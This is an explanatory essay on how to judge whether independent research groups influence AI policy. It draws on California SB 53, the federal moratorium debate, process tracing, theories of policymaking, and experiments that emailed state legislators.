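# When do independent research groups change AI policy?

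## What it means for research to change a policy, and how one could tell

Independent research groups are organisations outside government, and outside the companies that a policy would regulate, that produce analysis meant to inform policy. On artificial intelligence (AI), they publish reports on what new systems can do, propose and comment on rules, brief legislators' staff, and train people who later take government jobs. Some want more regulation of AI, some want less, and others care mainly about civil rights or competition with China. Many say their work has changed the law. To check such a claim, one has to know what counts as a change, and what evidence would distinguish a group that altered a decision from one that was working on the issue but had no effect on the outcome it wanted.

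### The groups and their neighbours

Think tanks, such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, employ researchers to write about policy full time. Carnegie published Bommasani, Arora and colleagues' *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025) with a notice that Carnegie itself takes no position on public policy. University centres do similar work. NYU's CSMaP surveys state technology policy every year, and its *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating* used that survey to report that 41 states had enacted 107 pieces of AI-related legislation in a year. Evaluators test AI systems directly. The nonprofit METR, for example, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks. Advocacy nonprofits with policy staff, such as Encode, work for particular laws. Encode was a sponsor of a California AI safety law in 2025, which in that state means an outside organisation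 that proposes a bill and works to get it passed.

Company lobbyists also bring evidence to officials, but their employer stands to gain or lose from the rule. The material they bring also differs. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US federal AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters. Independence is a matter of degree and depends on money, access and staff ties. AI companies fund academic research, and nonprofits have donors with views of their own.

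Government's own advisers do not count as independent. Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist who spent much of her career studying how officials use research, listed those available to the US Congress in a 1987 address, *Evaluation for Decisions*: the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office, the General Accounting Office and the Office of Technology Assessment (which Congress closed in 1995). These offices work for a client, whereas an outside group usually picks its own question and has to find its own readers. Its independence may even count against it. Weiss observed that legislators were often more receptive to interest groups than to academics who claimed to be impartial, because they understood what an interest group wanted and wondered what the academic wanted.

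Some bodies fall in between. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of outside scholars how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was their answer, and it stated that the contributors did not speak for their institutions. One of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was president of Carnegie at the time. Because an official chose the question and independent scholars wrote the reply, the report is a convenient but awkward example for much of what follows.

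### Where in the life of a policy influence can occur

Research can first affect whether officials regard something as a problem at all. It can then supply a proposal, or change the text of a bill or rule, such as a definition, an exemption or the size of a fine. It can affect whether the measure passes and, if it does, how an agency writes guidance and decides whom to investigate. Finally, it can affect whether the policy survives, especially after a change of government.

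In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on evaluating advocacy, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt give unusual weight to that last stage, for which they borrow the term "policy durability". US airline deregulation lasted, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked like a triumph when it passed, was undone over the following years. A group that evaluates such reforms only when they are signed into law will rate the two as equally successful.

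A group can succeed at one stage and fail at another. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) passed in 2025, but legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A group that cared most about audits therefore failed to get what it wanted most, even though the bill passed. For groups that want less regulation, success often means that a bill fails, which leaves no enacted clause to compare with their reports.

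Uptake is any traceable use of outside analysis by a legislator or agency, from a citation to a clause based on it. A policy outcome is a change in what government decides or carries out. Uptake is far easier to find, but it does not show that the outcome would have been different without the research.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Officials use research in different ways, usually sorted into three types: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. This scheme is commonly associated with Weiss, but Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace the terms "instrumental" and "conceptual" to Robert Rich's work on federal decision-making, the related idea of "enlightenment" to Weiss, and "symbolic" to Karin Knorr, all in 1977. Weiss's own 1979 list, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, had seven entries. The three-type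 scheme is therefore a condensation, but it is still useful.

Use is instrumental when an official can point to a specific action taken on the basis of the research. SB 53 is a fair candidate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", referring to the report Newsom had requested. The law covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and identifies them by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. California set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

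Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem without leading to any one decision. The California report took "trust but verify" as a principle for dealing with AI developers. Within weeks, Encode (2025) described SB 53 in those words. When Newsom signed the bill, the leaders of the expert group did the same in a statement that his office published in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A phrase like this can settle what a debate is about, in this case disclosure and checking rather than licences or bans. But it is weak evidence of where the idea came from, because Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous in arms control forty years earlier.

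In symbolic use, people cite research to support a position they already hold for other reasons. Newsom's office released the expert report in June 2025 under a headline that began *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), linking it to the dispute over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Newsom had little need for a study of frontier models to oppose that. Knorr also described a second form, in which an official announces a study as a sign of activity and puts off acting. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* recounts that Newsom announced the expert group in the message vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, so a sceptic could have seen the group as a way to delay. A law followed a year later, so the sceptic would have been at least partly wrong.

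One report thus fits under all three headings, depending on who was using it and when. Researchers had noticed this overlap by 1978. Alkin and King quote a paper from that year by Donald Pelz, in which evidence is used conceptually when it confirms an official's own judgment, and symbolically when the same evidence is shown to a legislative committee to justify that judgment.

Conceptual use is probably the most common. Weiss reported in 1987 that the results of a single study rarely redirect the programme it examined, but that general ideas from research do influence what officials take for granted. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One More Take on the Conceptual Use of Research Evidence* describes a later study of federal policymakers that also found conceptual use where many people would have expected instrumental use. Instrumental, or direct, use is harder to achieve because it requires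 a defined decision that depends partly on information, and clear findings that arrive while officials are still deciding and don't offend strong political interests. Conceptual use also leaves the least evidence, which makes the influence of research hard to measure.

### Why credit is hard to assign

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Encode lists the result among its wins and says it "built and still run[s] the historic coalition" against such attempts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Success Stories* calls the defeat "ARI's win". Demand Progress (2025) says it led a coalition of more than 140 groups. These statements can all be true, since coalitions overlap and have more than one organiser. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* records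 that seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* points to wide suspicion that industry was behind the provision. It is a separate question how the senators would have voted if any one of the three nonprofits had not campaigned, and On Think Tanks, a site about the sector, complains that claims of influence rarely address it.

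Research organisations often do not know whether their work changed a policy. For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) interviewed think tank staff around the world, and none claimed to have a universally useful measurement system. Chains of cause are long, and the effect of one report is hard to isolate from many other influences. An organisation can report its own activity, but this does not establish that a rule changed. For example, GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its research team grew from 11 to 17, that it had a record 74 fellows, and that alumni went on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. It also describes forecasts of how many models will cross various compute thresholds, which are meant to inform regulation.

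The choice of which groups to study also affects the conclusions. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt compare the campaign for US health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions, which failed in the same Congress. Both had years of preparation and a great deal of money, and Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mostly luck. Someone who studied only the health campaign would credit its success to a list of tactics, many of which the carbon campaign had also used. In an appeal for donations, Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote that the organisation was doing extremely important work and doing it well, but would have to close within 30 days unless it received more money. Interviews with surviving groups would miss cases like that, because groups that fail also disappear.

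Finally, people sometimes want research to support a decision they have already made. In 1991 the National Institute of Justice contracted for a review of the evidence on DARE, an American programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. DARE told its state coordinators that the study would provide "ammunition" against critics, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001). When the preliminary results in 1993 were poor, DARE attacked the study in public and lobbied the institute to suppress it. Had the findings been favourable, DARE would have cited them widely, and an observer counting citations would have recorded a success for evidence-based policy. To judge whether research influenced a policy, it helps to ask what officials would have done with the opposite result.

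### Process tracing

Here, a group mattered to a decision if the decision would have differed in content or timing without the group's work. Experiments can answer some questions about influence, but they can't test this for a single decision, because nobody can rerun the decision without the group. Political scientists study such cases with process tracing, in which they take a causal claim about one case and work out what evidence should exist if the claim is true and what should exist if it is false.

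Four kinds of evidence do most of the work, and SB 53 has something of each.

- **Timing.** Research has to reach officials before they decide. An early version of the bill, as LegiPlex (2025) records it, declared only an intention to legislate and mentioned the expert group's findings as a possible basis. The detailed amendments came in July, three weeks after the final report.
- **Match of text.** The law's opening findings name the expert group, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces them. An operative clause with a peculiar definition or number from a report would be stronger evidence, because drafters are unlikely to hit on it by chance.
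- **Testimony of decision-makers.** The office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that the bill drew on the report, in a statement that the California Legislature printed in a bill analysis. Politicians gain by citing experts, though, so testimony is worth more when it is private, or inconvenient to the person giving it.
- **Rival explanations.** The ideas may have been in circulation already. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* remarks on how closely the draft report's principles echoed the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Or the decisive force may have been industry lobbying, which had made that earlier bill its chief target.

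Evidence that fits the favoured story and its rivals equally well is worthless for choosing between them, however much of it there is. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the group mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds (1 to 1) that a group mattered, then finds a distinctive clause from its report in the law. The investigator judges that this would happen 30% of the time if the group mattered and 10% of the time if it did not. Because the evidence is three times as likely if the group mattered, the odds become 3 to 1, and the probability that it mattered rises from 50% to 75%. The table applies the same rule to other evidence, one piece at a time. All its figures are illustrative.

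| Evidence | Chance if the group mattered | Chance if it did not | From 50%, if found | From 50%, if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive clause appears in the law | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Official names the report as a reason | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Report came out before the decision | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |
| Group claims credit | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

If research came before a policy, that is only very weak evidence that it changed the policy, though coming afterwards nearly rules that out. A distinctive clause that appears in both the research and the policy is much better evidence. The lack of one weakens the case only somewhat, since research can influence a policy without its wording being used.

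The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Most advocacy fails, so a starting probability of 50% may be too high. If it is 10%, the same clause raises the probability only to 25%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the probability from 75% to 90%, but a press release that repeats the committee's analysis adds nothing.

The percentages are judgments, and two careful people may disagree about them. According to the guidance site BetterEvaluation, evidence strong enough to confirm one explanation and exclude the rest is rare in practice. Process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the size of an intervention's net effect, as IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes. The methods chapter *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* concludes that adding explicit numbers to the method "holds promise,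 but not yet proof" of improving causal inference. The main benefit of the numbers may be that an investigator has to write down how likely the evidence would be if the group had made no difference.

A claim of credit is weak evidence of influence, because a group on the winning side will usually claim a share of the win whether or not it mattered. Groups have donors to satisfy and staff to encourage, and most sincerely believe that they helped. With the table's figures, a claim raises the probability that the group changed the policy only from 50% to 54%. Silence would be more informative, since a group that had changed a law would seldom keep quiet about it. A detailed claim is more useful than a general one, because others can check a named meeting, a dated draft or a particular clause.

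## What theories of policymaking predict

To trace whether a research group changed a decision, an investigator has to judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if the group had influenced it. Theories of why some proposals become law can guide those judgments, and three from political science have fairly definite implications for policy researchers. John Kingdon's multiple streams theory implies that a proposal has to be ready before officials want it. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework implies that research mostly helps people who already agree with it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, which overlaps with work on framing, implies that a group gains most by changing what an issue is about or which institution handles it. None of these scholars set out to explain think tanks in particular, so each prediction depends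 on a further inference that a defender of the theory could dispute.

### Multiple streams: readiness before attention

Kingdon studied US federal health and transport policy and concluded, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), that policymaking often doesn't follow the expected order, in which officials notice a problem, collect options and pick the best one. He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations where problems, solutions and decision-makers turn up separately and combine unpredictably (Signé, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

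Kingdon distinguished three streams of activity. In the problem stream, many conditions compete for officials' attention, and one can gain it through a jump in a statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a focusing event such as an accident. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. The streams move at different speeds, and most of the theory's implications for researchers follow from this. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, stress that attention lurches from issue to issue while a workable solution takes time to develop.

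Kingdon called the slow part "softening up". The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces his description, in which "ideas are floated, bills introduced, speeches made", and drafters then amend their proposals in response to the reaction and float them again. A proposal tends to survive if specialists think it would work, if it fits the values of the people who would have to accept it, and if its expected cost is tolerable. Much of what survives recombines older ideas. This makes credit hard to assign, because a proposal that has gone through years of softening up has many authors, and the final clause may resemble several groups' reports equally well.

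Major change becomes possible during a policy window, a short period when the streams meet and there is attention to a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness at the same time. Policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who invest time and resources in a proposal, then attach it to whatever problem officials are worrying about. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon also compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, since they can't do more than circumstances allow.

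Signé describes lobbyists and campaigners as the visible policy entrepreneurs, while academics and analysts tend to be hidden ones. In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) divide the participants more finely, including a category called the "instrument constituency", people attached to a particular policy tool. A research group that has spent years recommending licensing for one problem after another would belong in this category.

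Suppose an AI system helps an attacker shut down several hospitals in March, and a legislature wants a bill by June. One group has already drafted an incident-reporting rule and estimated its cost. A friendly legislator introduced the rule without success, and the group has since rewritten it to meet the objections, so it can give the legislature a draft within days. Another group begins a careful study in March. That study may be better, but it is published the following year, after the hearings are over and too late for the officials writing the bill.

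The prediction, then, is that officials use work that groups finished before a window opened and seldom use work that groups began afterwards. The test is what happens between the opening of the window and the decision, since research cannot influence a decision officials have already taken. The prediction would be wrong if, across many cases, officials regularly adopted proposals that research groups started during that period, or if they used early work no more often than late work. Finished reports that nobody used would not refute it, because most windows close before anyone takes advantage of them.

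California's expert report is a hard case for this prediction. The scholars began it after Newsom's veto, in time for SB 53, but its principles resembled those of the vetoed bill, so a defender of Kingdon could reply that the proposal predated the report. An investigator therefore has to date both the proposal and the publication, and to say beforehand which date counts.

### Whether anyone can identify a window in advance

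The main objection to Kingdon is that people recognise windows only after the fact. An analyst can always find a moment when the three streams met if a bill passes, or conclude that the window never opened or closed too soon if it fails. Used this way, the theory can't predict whether a bill will pass. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn that confusing a metaphor with a model can hold back the development of testable theories, and they apply the warning to multiple streams. Even a sympathetic handbook chapter, *John W. Kingdon*, describes the window and the "coupling" of streams within it as potentially the most theoretically difficult parts of Kingdon's book.

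One reply is that some windows are scheduled. An investigator can list elections, budget deadlines, statutory reviews and the expiry dates of laws before knowing what happened. Accidents are not scheduled, but their dates at least do not depend on how the legislature later reacted.

Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events, such as accidents, do not automatically open windows for policy change. Whether they do depends on how much interest in the subject already exists, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. An analyst can therefore compare similar events, some followed by legislation and some not, to see whether prepared groups made the difference. This is a much better test than starting from laws that passed. Research groups may also have a role earlier in the process, since a group that can immediately explain what caused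 an accident may help it open a window.

Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis set out five propositions, with indicators for each stream, to help identify an open window. In the problem stream, action is more likely when a social indicator changes suddenly, when officials get credible feedback on an earlier policy failure, or after a focusing event. A proposal is more likely to succeed if it is feasible, fits prevailing values and has an acceptable budget. Politics is favourable when the governing party "owns" the issue, the proposal matches the national mood and organised opposition is limited. An investigator could score several of these indicators before a vote. National mood is harder to score, and an investigator may judge an entrepreneur skilful only because the entrepreneur won.

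Nicole Herweg and colleagues refined the theory further by splitting the window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a policy idea come together and produce a proposal. In the later decision window, politicians bargain over whether to adopt it, and party numbers and vetoes matter more. Øvald revised their model in 2024, arguing that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act and that the proposal still has to be completed afterward. If Øvald is right, there may be a good deal of time for new research to enter the process after attention peaks, especially in a legislature that negotiates for years. Kingdon's original prediction should then be more accurate for quick decisions than for slow ones.

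These replies show that a careful study can avoid circular reasoning, though not that most studies do. For AI policy, the safest procedure is to define the window from the public record, using the date of an incident, an election or a bill's introduction, before checking whose research officials used. An investigator who cannot do that can still record when a group began and finished its work and when officials decided.

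### Advocacy coalitions: arming allies

Kingdon's theory does little to explain why people who read the same report draw opposite conclusions. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith, who developed their framework in the 1980s, started from that question. They wanted to give scientific and technical information more weight than earlier theories had, and they expected people to filter it through their existing beliefs.

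The unit of study in the advocacy coalition framework is the policy subsystem, which consists of a subject, a territory and everyone who regularly tries to influence policy there, including officials, companies, nonprofits, scientists and journalists. Within a subsystem, people who share core policy beliefs form advocacy coalitions and coordinate over years. Weible and Nohrstedt report in *The advocacy coalition framework* that most subsystems contain one to five coalitions. The framework sorts beliefs into three layers.

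- **Deep core beliefs** are general values, such as how far to trust governments over markets.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply those values to one field, for example the belief that a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.
- **Secondary beliefs** concern details, such as where to set a compute threshold or how many days a company has to report an incident.

People give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in their policy core beliefs. They also tend to exaggerate the power and malice of their opponents, which Sabatier and colleagues called the "devil shift". In a heated conflict, people therefore see a report from the other side as an attack and read it to find flaws. The framework also includes the hypothesis that leaders of cause-driven groups are more constrained in the positions they can express than leaders of trade associations, presumably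 because their members joined for the cause. These leaders may therefore have less room to change their minds.

Research can still help a coalition. Sabatier and Weible list information as one of six coalition resources, alongside legal authority, public opinion, supporters who will turn out, money and skilful leadership. A good study gives allies arguments, helps them recruit and lets them answer technical objections, but it can't make up for a lack of votes.

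The framework distinguishes major policy change, which alters the core of a policy, from minor change in its details. Its four paths to change are:

1. an event outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government;
2. an event inside it, such as an accident involving the technology, which makes blame more likely;
3. policy-oriented learning, a lasting change in beliefs or intentions that results from experience;
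4. a negotiated agreement, most likely in a "hurting stalemate", when both sides find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to go.

Weible and Nohrstedt argue that major change needs at least one of these but that none is enough by itself, because someone still has to exploit the opportunity. Research contributes most directly through learning, but it may matter just as much after an accident or during a negotiation. An older hypothesis in the framework is more discouraging for outsiders. It holds that a policy's core will not change much while the coalition that created it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. A US federal law that overrode state AI laws would be an example of an imposed change.

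Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate. With too little conflict, neither side pays attention, and with too much, both defend their positions. They also expected more learning where good numerical data and accepted theory exist, and more about natural systems than social ones, because people subject to a policy can respond strategically. AI does not fit neatly into either category. Evaluators can run controlled experiments on a model, but the companies that build models can respond strategically to the tests, and the most divisive claims concern systems that do not exist yet.

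The most important exception is the professional forum. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opposing coalitions to learn from each other when a forum was prestigious enough to make experts from both sides take part and professional norms governed the discussion. A scientific academy's panel might qualify if it included serious opponents, but not if its members agreed before they met, however eminent they were.

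Research can also change a decision without converting anyone in either coalition, because new technical information may persuade a policy broker. Brokers mainly want to limit conflict and find a reasonable settlement. A committee chair who needs a bill that both coalitions can tolerate is a typical candidate, though under the framework investigators have to find out who plays this role. If research changed the law this way, a survey of the two coalitions would show no effect.

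The theory predicts that outside analysis changes secondary beliefs and gives allies arguments, but rarely converts opponents except in professional forums. This prediction would be wrong if opponents often reversed their core positions after reading a report, with no election, accident or forum to explain the change. A single reversal would be weak evidence against it, because politicians also change position to follow voters or party leaders.

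The evidence only partly fits this prediction. Weible and Nohrstedt describe a 2009 review of the framework's applications, which found that learning within a coalition reinforces its beliefs but had mixed results on learning between coalitions and on professional forums. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents learned from each other on secondary matters, as expected, and also on the policy core, which the framework did not predict. It therefore seems safer to say that opponents rarely change each other's core beliefs than that they never do, but nobody has a good estimate of how often it happens.

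### What changes in a young policy field

The framework's developers recommended watching a field for ten years or more. Much policy on frontier models is newer than that, and people in a new field may not have settled beliefs to defend. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) studied three new policy fields in Switzerland: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and antibiotic resistance. They surveyed 22, 47 and 37 organisations respectively, asking which broad aims mattered to them, which policy instruments they supported and whom they coordinated with closely.

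Ingold and colleagues then divided the organisations in each field into two clusters twice, once by their broad aims and once by their views on instruments. In a mature field the two divisions should roughly match, because core beliefs ought to lead to preferences about instruments. They matched poorly in all three cases. On fracking, six organisations with green or left-wing priorities formed the smaller cluster on aims, while four others, which opposed a ban, formed the smaller cluster on instruments.

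Cooperation followed beliefs only loosely. In the antibiotics case, a minority that opposed market-based instruments reported 24% of all possible ties to the majority, while members of the majority reported only 16% of possible ties among themselves. The minority coordinated most with its own members, at 35%, but it had only five members and so 20 possible ties, which means one or two answers could noticeably change the result. Ingold and colleagues also did not study a mature Swiss field for comparison, and they note that shared beliefs predict cooperation less well in some established fields too, particularly where politics is collaborative.

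Still, the finding suggests that research groups should influence people's positions most early on, and less as coalitions harden. If organisations have not yet worked out which policy instruments follow from their values, a research group can help them decide, and it may have few committed opponents to convert. But even early influence may be limited, because Ingold and colleagues expect people to copy core beliefs from neighbouring fields. In AI policy, participants could bring theirs from privacy, internet regulation or arms control.

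They identify a young field by three signs: the issue or its framing is new, little or no policy exists, and it is unclear which jurisdiction should act. By late 2026, AI policy only partly fit this description. The European Union and California had laws on advanced models, but Americans were still arguing about whether states or Congress should regulate them. An investigator should therefore expect more persuasion in the earliest debates than in later ones, and should not treat "AI policy" as a single field that is either young or old.

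### Framing and punctuated equilibrium: changing the issue or the venue

An issue frame presents an issue as a particular kind of problem. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. One person may see this as a product-safety problem, another as a national security problem, and a third as a question about free access to scientific information. They can agree on every number in the study and still want different laws. Reframing changes which facts seem relevant, so it can change which policies people support without changing their factual beliefs.

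Baumgartner and Jones connected framing to institutions in their 1993 book. Legislators don't have time to follow every subject, so they leave most to specialists. A small group may then hold what Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly, controlling both the accepted understanding of an issue (its policy image) and access to the institution that decides it (its venue). Policy changes little while the monopoly lasts. If a new image draws in people who had ignored the subject, or critics find a more sympathetic venue, the monopoly can break and policy can change a great deal in a short time. This pattern of long stability and occasional bursts of change is called "punctuated equilibrium".

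Image and venue can reinforce each other. Describing an issue as technical keeps it with technical officials, who go on describing it that way. A new description may bring in another committee whose members have their own reasons to prefer it. Critics can also start by changing the venue, moving a question from a national legislature to a state one or from a legislature to the courts. Baumgartner and Jones called this venue shopping.

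In the United States, for example, evidence that smoking kills had been public for decades when Mississippi's attorney general sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. The suit shifted attention from smokers' choices to what smoking cost taxpayers, and moved the dispute from Congress to the courts. Other states copied it, and a national settlement followed in 1998. The legal claim depended on medical research, but new findings cannot explain why the change came when it did.

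This theory and Kingdon's have common origins, and Baumgartner and Jones did not set out to refute Kingdon, but the two theories differ over softening up. Kingdon expected a proposal to become acceptable slowly, among the specialists who already dealt with the subject. Cairney and Jones point out that, for Baumgartner and Jones, a venue with little commitment to existing policy may accept a radical proposal without that preparation. Kingdon's account therefore fits better when a familiar proposal passes through the usual committee after years of revision, and Baumgartner and Jones's fits better when a new proposal passes quickly in a body that had never handled the subject.

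The theory predicts that research groups gain influence more by redefining an issue or moving it to another venue than by adding evidence to a debate whose terms stay the same. New vocabulary, new participants or a new committee should therefore appear before a large change in policy. It would count against the theory if large changes regularly followed new research while the issue's definition and venue stayed the same, or if groups repeatedly succeeded in redefining or moving issues but policy did not change afterward.

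This prediction is hard to test for two reasons. Groups choose venues where they expect sympathy, so a win in a new venue may be due more to the people already there than to the group that brought the issue. Frames also come from many sources. Signé cites an argument by Khanal and colleagues that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", able to raise some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying and research. If officials start to discuss AI mainly as a race with China, for example, a think tank that used the phrase early is only one of several possible causes. Some new frames also fail to influence legislators. In a 2024 study of Congress that Signé describes, public attention to AI influenced policymakers' agendas on the economics of AI but not on its ethics.

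### How far researchers have tested these theories

Researchers have often applied multiple streams theory. Michael Jones and colleagues started from 1,933 citations of multiple streams work and found 311 applications in articles from 2000 to 2013. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis repeated the search for 2014 to 2022 in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. They found 3,459 articles that cited the theory, 334 of which were described in their abstracts as applying, testing or examining it. Of these, 261 used it to explain a case or topic, and the other 73 combined it with another theory. The yearly number rose from 19 to 59, and the cases came from 66 countries. About a quarter of the cases concerned health, and about a quarter concerned governance.

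Frequent use of Kingdon's theory does not confirm it, though. Cairney and Jones report that most of the articles in the earlier review used his ideas only superficially. They then read 41 articles, mostly from a list compiled by Zahariadis, which they treated as a best-case sample. Few of these connected their findings with wider policy theory, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. DeLeo and colleagues repeat another complaint from the earlier review, that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. If two researchers mean different things by "window", their results cannot be combined. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, blames this problem on the flexibility that made the theory popular. DeLeo and colleagues report that an international network of scholars has since begun to work from shared hypotheses. This should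 make it easier for a study to find evidence against the theory.

The coalition framework has always had explicit hypotheses, and its developers began checking them early. *Evaluating the advocacy coalition framework* (1994) considered six case studies, on subjects from Canadian education to American telecommunications, and found them generally supportive but proposed several revisions. One review found 80 applications between 1987 and 2006, about four a year. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) found 161 more between 2007 and 2014, about twenty a year. According to Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes, a later review examined 148 policy processes in 67 articles from the same eight years. It found several routes to policy change and identified threats to the validity of the framework's core claims.

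In the original framework, major policy change required an event outside the subsystem. After Sabatier and Weible's 2007 additions, an internal event, learning or a negotiated agreement could take its place. These revisions may well have made the framework more accurate, but they also made it harder to refute, because almost any major reform has at least one of the four in its history. The framework's claim about who learns from research is easier to refute, and so more useful here.

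The reviews of both theories show that scholars in many countries find the concepts useful. They don't report how often predictions about research groups were right, and that rate couldn't be calculated from studies of successful reforms alone. The theories can help an investigator decide what evidence to look for, but they don't justify a high starting probability that any particular group mattered.

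### Predictions and what would count against them

The same law can fit all of these predictions. A group might have a proposal ready, give it to allies who already agreed, and win because a new frame brought another committee into the debate. Cases where the predictions diverge are more informative. Suppose a legislator who distrusts regulation votes for an AI bill once its supporters present it as child protection. If the legislator still distrusts regulation afterwards, the reframing worked without converting them. If they go on to support other AI rules unrelated to children, that suggests something closer to a change in core beliefs.

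| Theory | Prediction about research groups | Signs to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Officials use proposals that were ready before a window opened and seldom use proposals begun afterwards | Drafts, hearings or failed bills older than the window; one proposal attached to different problems over time | Officials regularly adopt proposals begun after the window opened, or early work does no better than late work |
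| Advocacy coalitions, settled field | Analysis changes details and arms allies, but rarely converts opponents outside professional forums | Allies cite the work most; opponents or brokers accept a new threshold or deadline, while opponents keep their position on regulation | Opponents often reverse core positions after reading outside analysis, with no election, accident or forum to explain it |
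| Advocacy coalitions, young field | Research influences positions most in the early years, before coalitions harden | Organisations cooperate across camps and hold unsettled views on instruments | Camps are as rigid at the start as they are ten years later |
| Framing and punctuated equilibrium | Influence comes from redefining an issue or moving it to another venue | New vocabulary, participants or committees appear before a large policy change | Large changes regularly follow new research while the issue's image and venue stay the same, or successful reframing and changes of venue rarely lead to policy change |

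## Experiments that gave research to legislators and officials

Researchers can randomly choose which legislators or officials receive research, then compare the actions of those who received it with the actions of those who didn't. Because chance decides who gets the research, the research probably caused any difference too large to put down to luck. These field experiments measure average effects across many people, but they can't show whether a single decision would have been different without a particular group. Researchers can also randomise only what they control, usually one email, meeting or presentation, and they have to choose an outcome they can count within a year or two.

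### Emails about AI

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email all US state legislators, about 7,300 people. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The control messages contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the issue frame, with some emails stressing economics and geopolitics and others stressing ethics and social effects. The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

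Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, according to the abstract of their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. They judged the two equally effective. The economic and ethical frames also did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Legislators responded more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed AI laws. The last result fits the idea that people are most receptive to outsiders while a policy field is young.

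Schiff and Schiff call the stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured attention, not votes or laws. A legislator can click on a fact sheet and disagree with all of it, or an assistant may have done the clicking. Equal interest in the two frames also doesn't mean that they would lead to the same bills. To test the theories of framing, a researcher would have to find out which committees took up the issue afterwards and how their members voted.

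A rise of 30% is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. Suppose that each type of message went to a third of the legislators, about 2,430 people, and that 3% of those who got the control message, or 73 legislators, engaged with it. A 34% rise would bring the number to 98, an increase of 25 legislators (1 percentage point), or one for every two states. If the control rate were 10%, the same rise would take the number from 243 to 326, an increase of 83 legislators (3.4 percentage points).

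In the summer of 2020, a research team sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators, and 46% never opened any of them, according to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*

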